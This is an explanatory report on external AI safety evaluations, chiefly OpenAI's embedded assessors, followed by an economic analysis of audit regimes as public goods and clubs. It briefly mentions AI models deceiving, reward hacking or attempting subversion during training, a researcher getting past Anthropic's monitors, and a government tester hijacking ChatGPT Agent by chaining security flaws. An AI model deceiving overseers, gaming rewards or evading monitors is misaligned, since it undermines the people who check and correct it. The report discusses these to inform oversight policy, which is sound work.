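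METR will first carry out a narrower but in-depth search for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. Under OpenAI's terms, as Mowshowitz quotes them, METR sets its own priorities within that run and can examine the model's attempts at tasks and the monitors' records. OpenAI and METR have also preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, which would examine the monitors.

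Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine how well OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task properly). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December, with a fuller assessment intended for early 2027. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff who take part.

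Goodfire studies the internal workings of models and will use its tools to monitor and debug training runs. OpenAI says its own researchers are the main audience for the findings, although Goodfire will publish some of the results. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down, which at least suggests that the firm values its independence. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but rivals will learn less from it than from the other three assessments.

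### What the evaluators may publish

Apollo Research and Transluce both decide their own conclusions, and OpenAI can ask both to remove confidential information from their reports. In Apollo's case this can include the evidence behind a conclusion, but OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Both evaluators can tell readers how the redactions affected their conclusions. Transluce will also publish a record of the access it requested and what OpenAI approved or declined.

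Under a further rule, Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it (the agreement calls this an attestation) or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that someone turned off a monitor during a training run. Apollo could publish this if it found the gap in the logs. Otherwise it would need OpenAI's confirmation, and if OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions.

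The rule has a sensible purpose, since an engineer may be mistaken or repeating gossip. But the most useful thing an employee can tell an evaluator is often something nobody wrote down. In those cases, the company decides whether the public hears it, and the public may learn only that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

Transluce accepted a stricter limit on publication. It has access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish any results about such models. The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside the company's management will see them, but other developers and the public will not. This is a large gap if the main danger comes from models that the company has not released. METR's earlier pilot was more open, because METR could publish conclusions about internal models without any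 company's approval.

### The dispute over employee-like access

Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to the employee-like access Altman had promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story, quotes several critics, including Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale. Von Arx said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

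Even Apollo can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must tell OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. These terms are likely to deter employees who want to report a problem discreetly. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety staff OpenAI had dismissed in October, had been the company's technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that Altman's promise now looked like an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly.

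OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Some limits on access are also in the public's interest. For instance, letting an evaluator copy a model's weights would create another way for someone to steal them.

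In early December, Alex Meinke, head of research at Apollo, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the evaluation's whole scope as part of one model's training, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), which relays reporting by TechCrunch. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access OpenAI planned to give. Chen said the evaluators had access to OpenAI's largest training run so far, transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. He was also disappointed that Meinke had tried to influence the decision in public while the two sides were still talking.

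Neither side named a request that OpenAI had refused, so an outsider cannot tell who is right. If Meinke is right, Apollo might be able to examine whether training rewarded subversion in part of one training run. It could not determine from that whether models had ever attempted subversion while staff were using them, which is another of the four claims. Nightingale's researchers predicted in a memo that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

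OpenAI could answer that Apollo's work has two stages and that the first was always meant to focus on training. If so, the dispute might end with wider access in the second stage. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that the agreement limits Apollo to agreed claims, models and periods, and lets OpenAI withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons. These terms are loose enough that both sides could believe they were keeping to the agreement.

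Apollo Research could at least make its complaint publicly, because it had insisted on the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI would find it hard to narrow or end that work without Apollo saying so, whereas METR's pilot let a company drop out of the exercise without explanation.

### The White House accord

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has the widest list of American participants and requires much less detail than the agreements above. NPR reports that the six signatories pledged to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and to monitor what their AI systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions and values. One signatory, NVIDIA, mainly supplies chips, so the list does not exactly match the set of frontier developers.

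ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI has presented its four embedded assessments as support for its commitments under the accord. Another signatory might make the same claim after hiring one accounting firm to read its policies, and readers would have no way to compare the two companies.

### Federal testing and Meta

Some developers also let the American government test their models through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI says in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that it was among the first to sign voluntary agreements with both CAISI and its British counterpart.

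According to OpenAI's account, CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, and later attacked the released version. It found two new security flaws that it at first thought were useless to an attacker. When it combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent, the attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using in that session and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in.

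In June 2026 Meta was the last large American developer without a federal testing agreement. A few months earlier, however, it had taken part in METR's pilot, giving METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw reasoning. Its lack of a federal agreement therefore cannot simply mean that it objected to outside scrutiny.

Several things could explain why Meta joined METR's pilot but not federal testing. METR let participants withdraw quietly and agreed to avoid comparisons, which may have made the pilot less risky for Meta's reputation. A company may also be more willing to show its models to a nonprofit than to a government that can regulate it. Timing and slow negotiations could also be the reason. When Meta signed the White House accord in September, it pledged to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, but it could meet that pledge by using a private firm, without any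 federal testing.

### Participation by developer

The table shows which developers took part in METR's pilot, the embedded arrangements and the accord. A dash means that none of the announcements discussed above names an embedded evaluator for that developer, though it may still have one. No Chinese developers appear in METR's report or among the accord's signatories. The accord was between the White House and American companies, so the absence of Chinese developers is not evidence that they refused to sign.

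| Developer | METR's pilot, February to March 2026 | Embedded evaluators | White House accord, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Took part | Faculty (Accenture) | Signed |
| Google | Took part | — | Signed |
| Meta | Took part | — | Signed |
| OpenAI | Took part | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR, Transluce | Signed |
| SpaceXAI | Not in the published report | — | Signed |
| NVIDIA | Not in the published report | — | Signed |
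| Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek | Not in the published report | — | Not among the signatories |

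## How much safety is lost when one developer stays outside?

If developers A to D accept a verifier and developer E refuses, the public might lose a fifth of the possible benefit, all of it, or almost none. The loss depends on the danger, because the efforts of separate developers combine differently against different dangers.

### Three ways that efforts combine

Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good was the sum of what everyone contributed. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, called this rule summation and described two others. Under the weakest-link rule, everyone gets only as much as the smallest contribution provides. Under the best-shot rule, the largest contribution alone determines the amount.

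In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian illustrates the rules with a city's defences. The strength of a single wall may depend on the builders' combined effort. If attackers can climb the wall at its lowest point, only the worst builder's section matters. If there are several walls, only the highest one may matter. The table applies the rules to the five developers, each of which can make at most 10 units of effort.

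| Rule | What determines everyone's safety | Result if A to D each make 10 units of effort and E makes 2 | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | The total effort | 42 out of 50 | Independent accidents at separate companies |
| Weakest link | The smallest effort | 2 out of 10 | Misuse through the least guarded capable model |
| Best shot | The largest effort | 10 out of 10 | Published safety research |

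The economist Scott Barrett applied the same rules to countries in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). Cutting greenhouse gas emissions is a summation problem, because a tonne counts the same wherever it comes from. Eradicating a disease is a weakest-link problem, because one country that still has the disease can undo the effort. Inventing a polio vaccine was a best-shot problem, because researchers in the United States did it and the whole world uses the result.

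Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* adds two categories, which *Friendly AI as a global public good* (Wulfsohn, 2016) applies to AI. Mutual restraint means countries all refrain from something, such as testing nuclear weapons. Coordination means they all do the same thing, such as using one standard for oil tankers. Wulfsohn treats making a superintelligent system safe as a best-shot technical problem, and a race between governments to build one as a failure of mutual restraint. A limit on the pace of AI development would also require mutual restraint, while a common format for audit reports would require only coordination.

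In a weakest-link problem, one party's failure cancels what the others achieved. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, put basic safety capabilities in this category because unsafe development anywhere could endanger everyone. But greenhouse gases also affect everyone wherever they come from, and cutting them is a summation problem. An accident at E could harm the whole world, but verifiers would still have prevented accidents at A to D.

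### Accidents at separate companies

As an example with invented figures, suppose that an unverified developer has a 2% chance of causing a serious accident in any year, that a verified one has a 0.5% chance, and that accidents at different companies are independent.

Without verification, each developer has a 98% chance of avoiding an accident for the year, so the chance of at least one accident among the five is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. If all five accept verification, which raises each developer's chance of avoiding an accident to 99.5%, the chance of at least one falls to 1 − 0.995⁵, or 2.5%. If only A to D accept, it is 1 − (0.995⁴ × 0.98), or 3.9%.

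Full participation therefore lowers the risk by 7.1 percentage points. If only E stays outside, the risk falls by 5.7 points, about 79% as much, and E accounts for roughly half of the risk that remains.

The 79% hardly depends on the invented risk levels. If both were ten times smaller, four developers would still deliver about 80% of the benefit. The figure depends much more on the assumption that the five developers are equal. In a review of Barrett's book, Anomaly (2009) points out that Monaco and Montenegro emit too little greenhouse gas to have a significant effect on the climate, so an agreement can succeed without them. It could hardly succeed without the largest emitters. Similarly, a regime loses little if the outsider is a small company with a weak model, and a great deal if it is the company that runs the most agents.

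The loss also depends on whether the developers' failures are independent. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* quotes a warning that AI agents built partly from the same components could have the same vulnerabilities. In the extreme case, all five developers use the same software and every accident comes from a flaw in it. An unverified developer misses such a flaw in 2% of years, and a verified one in 0.5%, when the flaw is so obscure that an unverified developer would miss it too.

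The chance of an accident somewhere is then 2% if nobody accepts verification, 0.5% if everyone does, and still 2% if only E refuses. With A to D participating, though, an accident would usually strike one company instead of five. Real developers share only some components, so the loss from E's absence probably lies between these cases.

### When risky work moves to the outsider

The calculation so far assumes that E carries on as before, but a regime may change what E does. Barrett describes "trade leakage" in pollution control, where cuts by some countries raise their industries' costs and polluting production shifts to countries that have not made cuts. Blomquist and colleagues warn of "regulatory flight", in which AI developers move their activities to places with lighter rules.

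Suppose the connection filter causes leakage that brings E new customers, and E spends the extra revenue on computing power and runs many more agents, with no better containment than before. If this raises E's yearly accident risk from 2% to 6%, the chance of an accident at one or more of the five developers becomes 7.9%. That is still lower than the 9.6% without the regime, but the reduction is only about a quarter of what full participation would achieve.

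The regime does more harm than good once E's risk passes about 7.8%. Verification cut the risk at each of four companies by 1.5 percentage points, or six points in all, so E's risk can rise almost six points from its original 2% before the gain disappears. If the audits reduced each participant's risk only to 1.5%, the break-even point would fall to about 4%, double E's starting level.

If risk is proportional to the amount of risky work, leakage alone would not make the regime harmful. Even if A to D moved all of their risky work to E, one unverified company would be doing what five unverified companies did before, with about the same total risk. The 7.9% figure is also somewhat pessimistic, because it keeps the participants' risk at 0.5% after they have lost work. If half of their risky work moved to E, tripling E's risk and halving their own, the total would be 6.9%.

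The regime would be worse than no regime only if work became more dangerous when it moved to E. This could happen if E grew too fast to supervise its agents, or attracted customers the other developers had turned away for good reason. If E's risk per unit of work doubled, the regime would do net harm once about 27% of each participant's work had moved. That is a large share, but it could move in a market where customers can change supplier quickly.

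An outsider can be dangerous even if no leakage has occurred. If E was careless from the start and always had a 6% risk, the chance of an accident somewhere would have been 13.3% without a regime, and participation by A to D lowers it to the same 7.9%. The regime has then reduced the risk by 5.4 points, compared with 1.7 points if it had caused E's risk to triple to 6%. Determining whether a regime made an outsider dangerous therefore requires knowing how dangerous that company was before.

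An outsider can also affect how careful the participants are. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* criticised the Chinese developer DeepSeek for releasing its V3.2 model in December 2025 without reporting any pre-release safety tests. DeepSeek may have run tests and kept the results private. Transformer was partly worried that American companies could argue that if dangerous models will exist anyway, they might as well release another. If this reasoning made A to D less careful, so that their risk rose to 1% each while E's stayed at 2%, the chance of an accident somewhere would be 5.9%. About half of the benefit of full participation would be lost, even if no users, employees or computers had moved to E.

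### Misuse through the least guarded model

Someone who wants an AI model's help with an attack can choose which model to ask. Suppose 100 people a year want such help, 20 from each of five developers. An unverified developer's safeguards stop 40% of the people who ask, and a verified developer's stop 95%. Without a verification regime, 60 people get help, compared with five if every developer takes part.

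If everyone keeps using the model they already use, four people get help from A to D and 12 from E. The regime has then stopped 44 of the 55 cases that full participation would have stopped, or 80%, so efforts add up much as they did with accidents. But if all 100 go to E, 60 of them get help, the same number as before the regime, and the other four developers' improved safeguards have made no difference. If half of the would-be attackers at A to D switch to E, 38 people get help, and the regime stops 40% of the cases that full participation would have stopped.

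The weakest-link rule therefore holds only when attackers know which model is least guarded, can reach it and find it capable enough. A determined attacker has good reason to look for that model, so serious misuse is probably closer to the weakest-link case than to summation. People who misuse a model on impulse may not try another after a refusal, and safeguards at four companies would stop many of them.

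Barrett classes defence against bioterrorism as a weakest-link problem, because a pathogen released in one country would make all the others vulnerable. His account of smallpox also shows that partial effort can help even when the full benefit requires everyone. Rich countries had eliminated the disease at home before the global eradication programme began, which protected their people from routine infection. But they had to keep vaccinating until smallpox was eradicated worldwide. Being able to stop saved the industrial countries an estimated $350 million a year.

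The number of developers has opposite effects under the two rules. Varian shows that when people differ in how burdensome they find effort, adding more of them makes a system more reliable if efforts add up and less reliable if the weakest link decides. For AI developers, part of the reason is that full participation becomes less likely as their number grows. If each developer has an independent 90% chance of joining a regime, the chance that all of them join is 59% with five developers and 35% with ten. One refusal out of ten removes about a tenth of the benefit under summation, but it may remove all of it under the weakest-link rule. The rules also affect how tempting it is to let others do the work, and therefore how many developers will join.

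### How far behind the outsiders are

A developer that stays outside is a weak link only if its model is capable enough to help an attacker. The best measurements of capability gaps between developers' models compare open-weight models with closed ones. These comparisons are an imperfect guide to outsiders, because a developer can refuse all checks and still keep its weights private. OpenAI and Google have also both published the weights of some models while taking part in external assessments.

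Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its general capabilities index. The average gap was 8 points, similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a lag of three months and about 7 points. The lag in cyber capabilities was longer, at six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* in October 2026. The strongest open-weight model on that measure was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

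These averages are quite uncertain. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on the general index. GPT-5.5, released the same week, scored 158.2. But Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges for the two scores overlap, running from 148 to 159 for Kimi K2.6 and from 155 to 166 for GPT-5.5.

When the best models are improving quickly, a short lag can also mean a large gap in ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), which uses a different index, found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from only 3.4 months earlier. GLM-5.2 scored 51, while the best closed model at the time scored 60.

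For misuse, the loss of safety depends on how long the participants' safeguards protect people before an outsider catches up. If closed models first become capable of a dangerous cyberattack in January, and the participants guard them well, a lag of six to seven months means that an open-weight model could do the same in July or August. Defenders have until then to repair the software that such an attack would exploit. The four participants' safeguards could therefore be very valuable even if an outsider eventually makes them useless. If E is the market leader, however, there is no lag, so defenders have no time to prepare.

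If a developer releases open weights while it stays outside, the release is hard to undo, since the developer cannot recall published copies and, according to Transformer, users can easily remove the guardrails. After people discovered that the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 could produce child sexual abuse material, its hosts withdrew it, but copies still circulate widely. If a closed developer accepted verification after a year outside, it could strengthen its safeguards for every user at once, while an open-weight developer could do this only for its next model.

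Leakage depends on whether an outsider's models are good enough for a customer's task, because most customers do not need the most capable model for everything. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, observes that many people still pay for the best closed model, but that costs fall enormously once an open model can do a given task. By August 2026, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had driven Anthropic's growth, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026). An outsider could therefore take a lot of ordinary business while its models were still months behind.

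Much of that movement would happen without any regime. A company that switches models to save money has not left because of the connection rule, so it shouldn't count as leakage. The regime is responsible only for customers who would have stayed had there been no audits. Their number probably depends on how much the requirements slow or restrict the product. A customer is unlikely to notice an auditor reading logs, but may well notice a filter that blocks half of an agent's connections.

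### Whether outsiders copy the participants' methods

The loss from E's absence may be smaller than in the accident calculation, because E can copy what participants publish. If A finds a better way to contain agents and explains it in a paper, E can use the method without accepting verification. Such research is a best-shot good, meaning that the benefit to everyone depends on the best single contribution. Little is lost when E refuses to join unless E would have done the best research itself, and even then E may still publish it while refusing audits.

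*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) lists a higher safety floor among the benefits of sharing techniques. Blomquist and colleagues argue that advances in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, usually spread through the field eventually, even if a company restricts them for a while. In the accident example, if copying halved E's risk to 1%, the chance of an accident somewhere would fall from 3.9% to 3.0%. Participation by four developers would then provide about 93% of the benefit of full participation.

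Copying can also offset leakage. If E's methods became twice as safe but it did three times as much risky work, its yearly risk would be 3%. The total would be 4.9%, and the regime would still achieve about two-thirds of its potential safety benefit.

But the methods help only if E is willing to use them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and argues that better methods are not enough without stronger incentives and accountability. If developers often fail to use the methods they already know, publishing more will help less than the best-shot rule implies. An outsider under pressure to catch up might copy a technique that makes its product more reliable and ignore one that slows its agents down.

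Participants may also publish less than the argument assumes. Blomquist and colleagues point out that some safety research, including work on interpretability, can help developers build more capable systems. A company may withhold such results for commercial reasons or to avoid helping a careless rival. What verifiers learn inside a company is often confidential too, so E may never see the most useful lessons.

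Some safeguards also depend on how a developer releases its models. A company that runs its own model can watch for misuse and ban dangerous users. A company that publishes its model's weights cannot do this for copies that other people run on their own machines, even though it can read exactly how it is done.

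## What do participants get that outsiders do not?

Developer E can use a method that A publishes, but not benefits that stay inside the regime, such as a confidential warning to participants. Economists analyse such benefits in two main ways. The theory of clubs concerns how many people should share something they can keep others from using. The joint-products model concerns how much effort people put into an activity that benefits both themselves and everyone else.

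### Buchanan's theory of clubs

Economic theory had dealt mostly with goods that one person uses up and goods that everyone shares. Buchanan (1965), in *An Economic Theory of Clubs*, tried to cover everything in between. One of his examples is a swimming pool that costs more than it is worth to any one person. If several people share it, each new member lowers the others' dues but takes up room in the water. At some point, the crowding from another member would outweigh the savings in dues, and the club should stop growing.

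Buchanan makes this precise by treating the number of people who share a good as something each of them cares about, alongside the amount of the good. Let X be the size of the pool, N the number of members and r money. Write u for the extra satisfaction a member gets from a little more of something, and f for the extra cost to that member. The best club then meets two conditions:

- uₓ/uᵣ = fₓ/fᵣ, so a slightly larger pool is worth exactly what it costs each member.
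- uₙ/uᵣ = fₙ/fᵣ, so the discomfort of one more member exactly equals the saving in dues.

The club has to meet both conditions together, because the best number of members depends on the size of the pool.

Buchanan concludes that for a purely public good, any group of limited size is too small, because a newcomer takes nothing away from the others and might help to pay. An audit regime produces some benefits that are public and some that are not. The lower risk of an accident is public, which suggests admitting every developer. But the verifier's time is limited, and a confidential test becomes harder to keep secret as more companies use it, which suggests limiting membership.

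Buchanan's theory assumes a club can easily exclude non-members, but it is harder to keep a warning about a software flaw from them than to keep them out of a swimming pool. He also limits the theory to people who join for economic reasons, so it does not explain an executive who accepts audits out of fear of what AI might do.

### One audit, two outputs

Cornes and Sandler (1984), in *Easy Riders, Joint Production, and Public Goods*, model a purchase that produces something for the buyer and something for everyone. Applied to audits, suppose A buys audit days at a price p. Each day yields β units of a private output, such as a certificate that helps A win contracts, and γ units of a public output, such as a lower risk of an accident that would hurt everyone. A takes the other developers' efforts as given and buys audit days until

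p = βv + γw

Here v is the most A would pay for one more unit of the private output, and w is the most it would pay for one more unit of the public output. A therefore stops buying days when the next one would cost as much as its two outputs are worth to A. The formula leaves out what the day is worth to everyone else, so A usually buys too few.

If β is zero, the audit is a pure public good. In the simplest case, where A's wealth does not affect how much safety it wants, A then does one less day of auditing for each extra day another developer does. With a larger β, A cuts back less, because B's audit can make the industry safer for A but cannot give A a certificate.

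As an example with invented numbers, suppose an audit day costs $10,000. The first day done anywhere in the industry is worth $12,000 to each of the five developers, and each further day is worth $100 less than the one before. Without private benefits, they stop after 20 days in total, or four each, because the next day would be worth exactly $10,000 to the developer that paid for it, leaving it no gain. But all five would benefit from that day, and as a group they would gain from continuing to 100 days, or 20 each. They therefore do only a fifth of the auditing that would be best for the group.

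If each developer also gets a private benefit of $10,000 from its own first audit day, and $500 less from each further day than from the one before, each does 12 days. Another day would then bring it about $4,000 in private benefits and $6,000 through lower risk, which together just cover the price. The best amount for the group is still 20 days each, since the private benefit has run out by then. The private benefit therefore raises the developers from 20% of the best amount to 60%.

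A developer that gets the private benefit also cuts its own audits less when the others do more. If the other four add six days of audits between them, it cuts one day, whereas a developer with no private benefit cuts six.

Cornes and Sandler propose this ratio of actual to best effort as an index of "easy riding", a term they prefer because people usually contribute too little rather than nothing. The best effort here counts only the developers' interests, and would be higher if it also counted the public's.

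Even identical developers can make very different efforts. In the example without private benefits, A, B, C and D could each do five days while E does none, and none of them would want to change. E's behaviour alone therefore doesn't show that its managers care less about safety. They may have expected the others to do the work.

A developer's willingness to pay for audits depends largely on whether its private benefit grows or shrinks as other developers do more. Suppose banks start asking for certificates only once several developers have them. A's certificate then becomes more valuable when B and C are audited, and A may respond by doing more audits. Cornes and Sandler show that this can happen when the two outputs are strong complements, meaning that more of one makes people value the other more. But if A's certificate mainly helps it stand out from uncertified rivals, A will have less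 reason to pay for audits once B and C have certificates too. The model does not establish which effect is stronger, so it does not predict whether a larger group will free ride more or less.

### Why the largest member may pay most

Developers also differ in how much they have to lose. In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) wanted to explain why larger NATO members spent a greater share of their national income on defence. They imagine two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, which pay the same price for a unit of defence but value it differently. Suppose Big Atlantis would buy 30 units on its own and Little Atlantis would buy 10. Once they are allies, Big Atlantis's 30 units protect both. Little Atlantis already has more defence than it would have bought, so it buys none.

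The result is less extreme when wealth affects how much defence a country wants, but the larger ally still pays a greater share of the costs than it receives of the benefits. Olson and Zeckhauser checked this against 1964 figures for 14 NATO members. The United States spent 9.0% of its national income on defence and Luxembourg 1.7%. Countries' ranks by income and by share spent had a moderate but statistically significant correlation of 0.49.

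In this model, the "larger" member is the one that places the higher total value on the shared good. Among AI developers, that might be the company with the most revenue to lose if a disaster led governments to restrict the whole industry. It might pay for a shared set of tests even if smaller developers contributed nothing. Its threat to stop paying would be weak, because it would lose more than they would if the testing ended.

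The model fits shared research and test development better than it fits inspections. A, the market leader, can pay for more tests, but extra inspections at A cannot replace the missing audit of E or stop E's agents from attacking someone.

The joint-products reply is that allies also get private benefits from their armies. Olson and Zeckhauser had accepted this, giving the example of Portugal sending troops to suppress the independence movement in Angola. That probably helps explain why Portugal had the second-smallest economy in their table but spent the second-highest share of its income on defence. They also noted that suspicion between allies can leave an alliance with larger forces, because each ally wants an army for its own reasons. Similarly, competition between A and B might lead both to buy more thorough audits, if customers can tell which audits are more thorough.

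Cornes and Sandler argue that the original model suited the 1960s, when NATO relied mainly on nuclear deterrence, which protected every ally at once. Under the doctrine of flexible response, which they date to 1973, European allies also needed conventional forces for the early stages of a war. A country can withdraw these forces for its own use, and a longer front spreads them thinner. Each ally should therefore have become less inclined to cut its spending when the others spent more. Sandler and a colleague tested this on nine allies and reported strong support for the prediction, although military budgets also respond to many other things.

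If this carries over to AI, how members split the costs will depend on what a regime mainly produces. A regime that mostly funds published research will probably rely heavily on its largest members. Smaller developers have more reason to pay their share if the regime mainly produces certificates and private findings.

### Which benefits can the regime withhold?

A benefit gives developers a reason to participate only if outsiders can't get it as easily. The table lists the likely benefits of an AI audit. "Documented" means an existing arrangement or law provides the benefit, and "conjecture" means the case for it here rests on argument or advocates' promises.

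| Benefit | Can the regime keep it from E? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Findings about a company's own systems | Yes | Documented in METR's pilot |
| Shared test suites | Yes, while the tests stay secret | Conjecture |
| Incident reports from other participants | For a limited time | Conjecture, though companies did report incidents privately to METR |
| Customers' trust | Only the part that depends on a certificate | The certificate is documented in a Connecticut law, the extra trust is conjecture |
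| Recruitment | Only partly | Conjecture |
| Better insurance or legal terms | Yes, if they depend on verification | Conjecture |

The first benefit goes to each audited company separately, not to the group. METR privately reported to each developer on its own risks, and the researcher who got past Anthropic's monitors gave the company a chance to repair them. E cannot get this from another company's audit because its systems are different, but it could hire a consultant to do similar work without accepting a common requirement or letting anyone publish the results.

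#### Tests and warnings

A shared test suite is closer to Buchanan's swimming pool. Suppose the verifier builds 200 ways of trying to get a connection past a filter. All four participants can use them without each paying to develop its own 200. The verifier has a good reason to keep the tests from E, because a developer that knows the exact tests can train its agents to pass them without making the agents safer. Participants could do this too, so the verifier might give them a practice set and keep the final tests to itself.

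Withholding the suite also leaves E's users and the public exposed if it would help E find a serious weakness. The regime could publish older tests once it has replaced them. Participants would still have the newest tests to themselves, and E could fix well-known faults.

The conflict between rewarding participants and protecting the public is sharper with incident reports. A report that agents can escape through a flaw in widely used software gives participants a few days' advantage, perhaps more. The software's maker will then want to publish a fix, and E will learn about the flaw. Withholding the warning until then makes membership more valuable because it leaves E in danger.

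Participants may also have selfish reasons to warn E. Olson and Zeckhauser observe that an alliance often cannot credibly threaten to abandon a country whose defeat would strengthen the common enemy. Similarly, if an accident at E would damage the public's trust in all five developers, A would be foolish to keep quiet about a flaw that could cause one. Participants can more easily withhold detailed accounts of how each of them responded than the warning, and those accounts may still be valuable.

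#### Customers and staff

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out that customers who cannot judge how risky an AI system is cannot pay more for a safer one. A believable certificate could help them judge, and so help participants benefit from their trust. It could also make careful development less costly for a company whose rivals are careless, because some customers would pay more for a safer system.

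The regime can refuse E a certificate, provided that it names the companies that passed, which METR's pilot did not do. Even then, E benefits if the participants' good record makes people trust AI in general. E could also advertise a certificate from a less demanding verifier, and many customers would struggle to tell the two certificates apart.

Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* reports that in May 2026 Connecticut authorised a voluntary pilot of its Independent Verification Organizations. Companies that take part are to earn a certificate that the market can trust, but this does not show whether customers will pay more for a certified product.

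Customers may also care about only part of what an audit covers. A bank will probably pay for an agent that is less likely to leak its records, but it has much less reason to pay for an audit of whether the developer's unreleased models could attack strangers' computers, because most of the harm would fall on other people. The developer and its customers could therefore get the smallest share of an audit's value when it covers the dangers that most concern the public.

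Recruitment might work in a similar way. Askell and colleagues note that employees of technology companies have shown they care about the social effects of what they build. A safety researcher choosing between similar jobs might prefer the audited company, and E cannot claim to have passed an audit it refused. But E can offer more money, more computing power or its own well-funded safety team. If audits make a participant's staff afraid to talk to evaluators, membership might make hiring harder.

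#### Insurance and legal terms

Insurers and legislatures can exclude outsiders more precisely, because they can write verification into a contract or a law. Fathom lists legal clarity and access to insurance among the incentives for companies to join. But an insurer that sends its own engineers to inspect E might offer it the same terms as participants. Developers would then get the lower premium for giving the insurer good evidence, and joining the regime would be only one way to do that.

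Fathom favours voluntary verification for harms to people and property, but considers dangers such as major cyberattacks and loss of control over AI too serious for participation to be optional. This division fits the joint-products model quite well. Customers and insurers will pay to avoid many ordinary harms, but a catastrophe could cost far more than any customer would pay to prevent or any insurer could cover.

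### How many members would the club choose?

Even if membership is valuable, the existing members may not want everyone to have it. Suppose the shared work of writing tests and setting up secure access costs $16 million a year, which the members split equally. Each additional member also costs every member $1 million a year through longer waits for evaluators, harder negotiations and a greater risk of leaks. With k members, the annual cost per member in millions of dollars is

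16/k + k

As more developers join, the first part falls and the second part rises. The third column below shows what happens if more evaluators become available and the loss from crowding halves.

| Members | Cost per member | Cost per member with more evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.0 | 16.5 |
| 2 | 10.0 | 9.0 |
| 3 | 8.3 | 6.8 |
| 4 | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 8.2 | 5.7 |

The cost per member is lowest with four members, at $8.0 million. If E joined, each existing member's part of the shared cost would fall by $800,000, from $4 million to $3.2 million, but crowding would cost each of them another $1 million. So the four would rather leave E out, even though it would pay its full share and might be safe.

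With more evaluators, E's arrival still saves each member $800,000 but adds only $500,000 in crowding costs. Each member's total cost falls from $6.0 million to $5.7 million, so the same four companies would now welcome E. The best size in this example is the square root of the shared cost divided by the crowding cost that each extra company adds per member, which gives four members in the first case and about 5.7 in the second. More expensive tests would also favour a larger club, because there would be more shared cost to split.

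Neither calculation includes the public's safety. In the earlier accident example, E's participation cut the yearly chance of an accident at any of the five developers from 3.9% to 2.5%. Admitting E to the more crowded club raises the total cost from $32 million to $41 million. Society would gain from spending the extra $9 million if a serious accident cost more than about $650 million. But the four members mainly consider the $200,000 that E's arrival would cost each of them.

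A government could persuade the four members to admit E fairly cheaply, by paying them a total of $800,000. The club could instead charge E $9 million and keep everyone else's cost at $8 million. E might then decide not to join, though building its own equivalent regime would cost it $17 million. If there were eight developers, the other four could form a second club of the same size. That would be efficient for both clubs, but they might choose different requirements, which would make it hard to compare their members.

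### The danger of a club of incumbents

Apart from crowding, A, B, C and D might want to exclude E because it is a competitor. Olson and Zeckhauser contrast alliances, which usually gain from having more members, with an industry of a few large firms, where each gains if a competitor goes bankrupt. The four participants are in both positions, since they want E to avoid a disaster but also want its customers.

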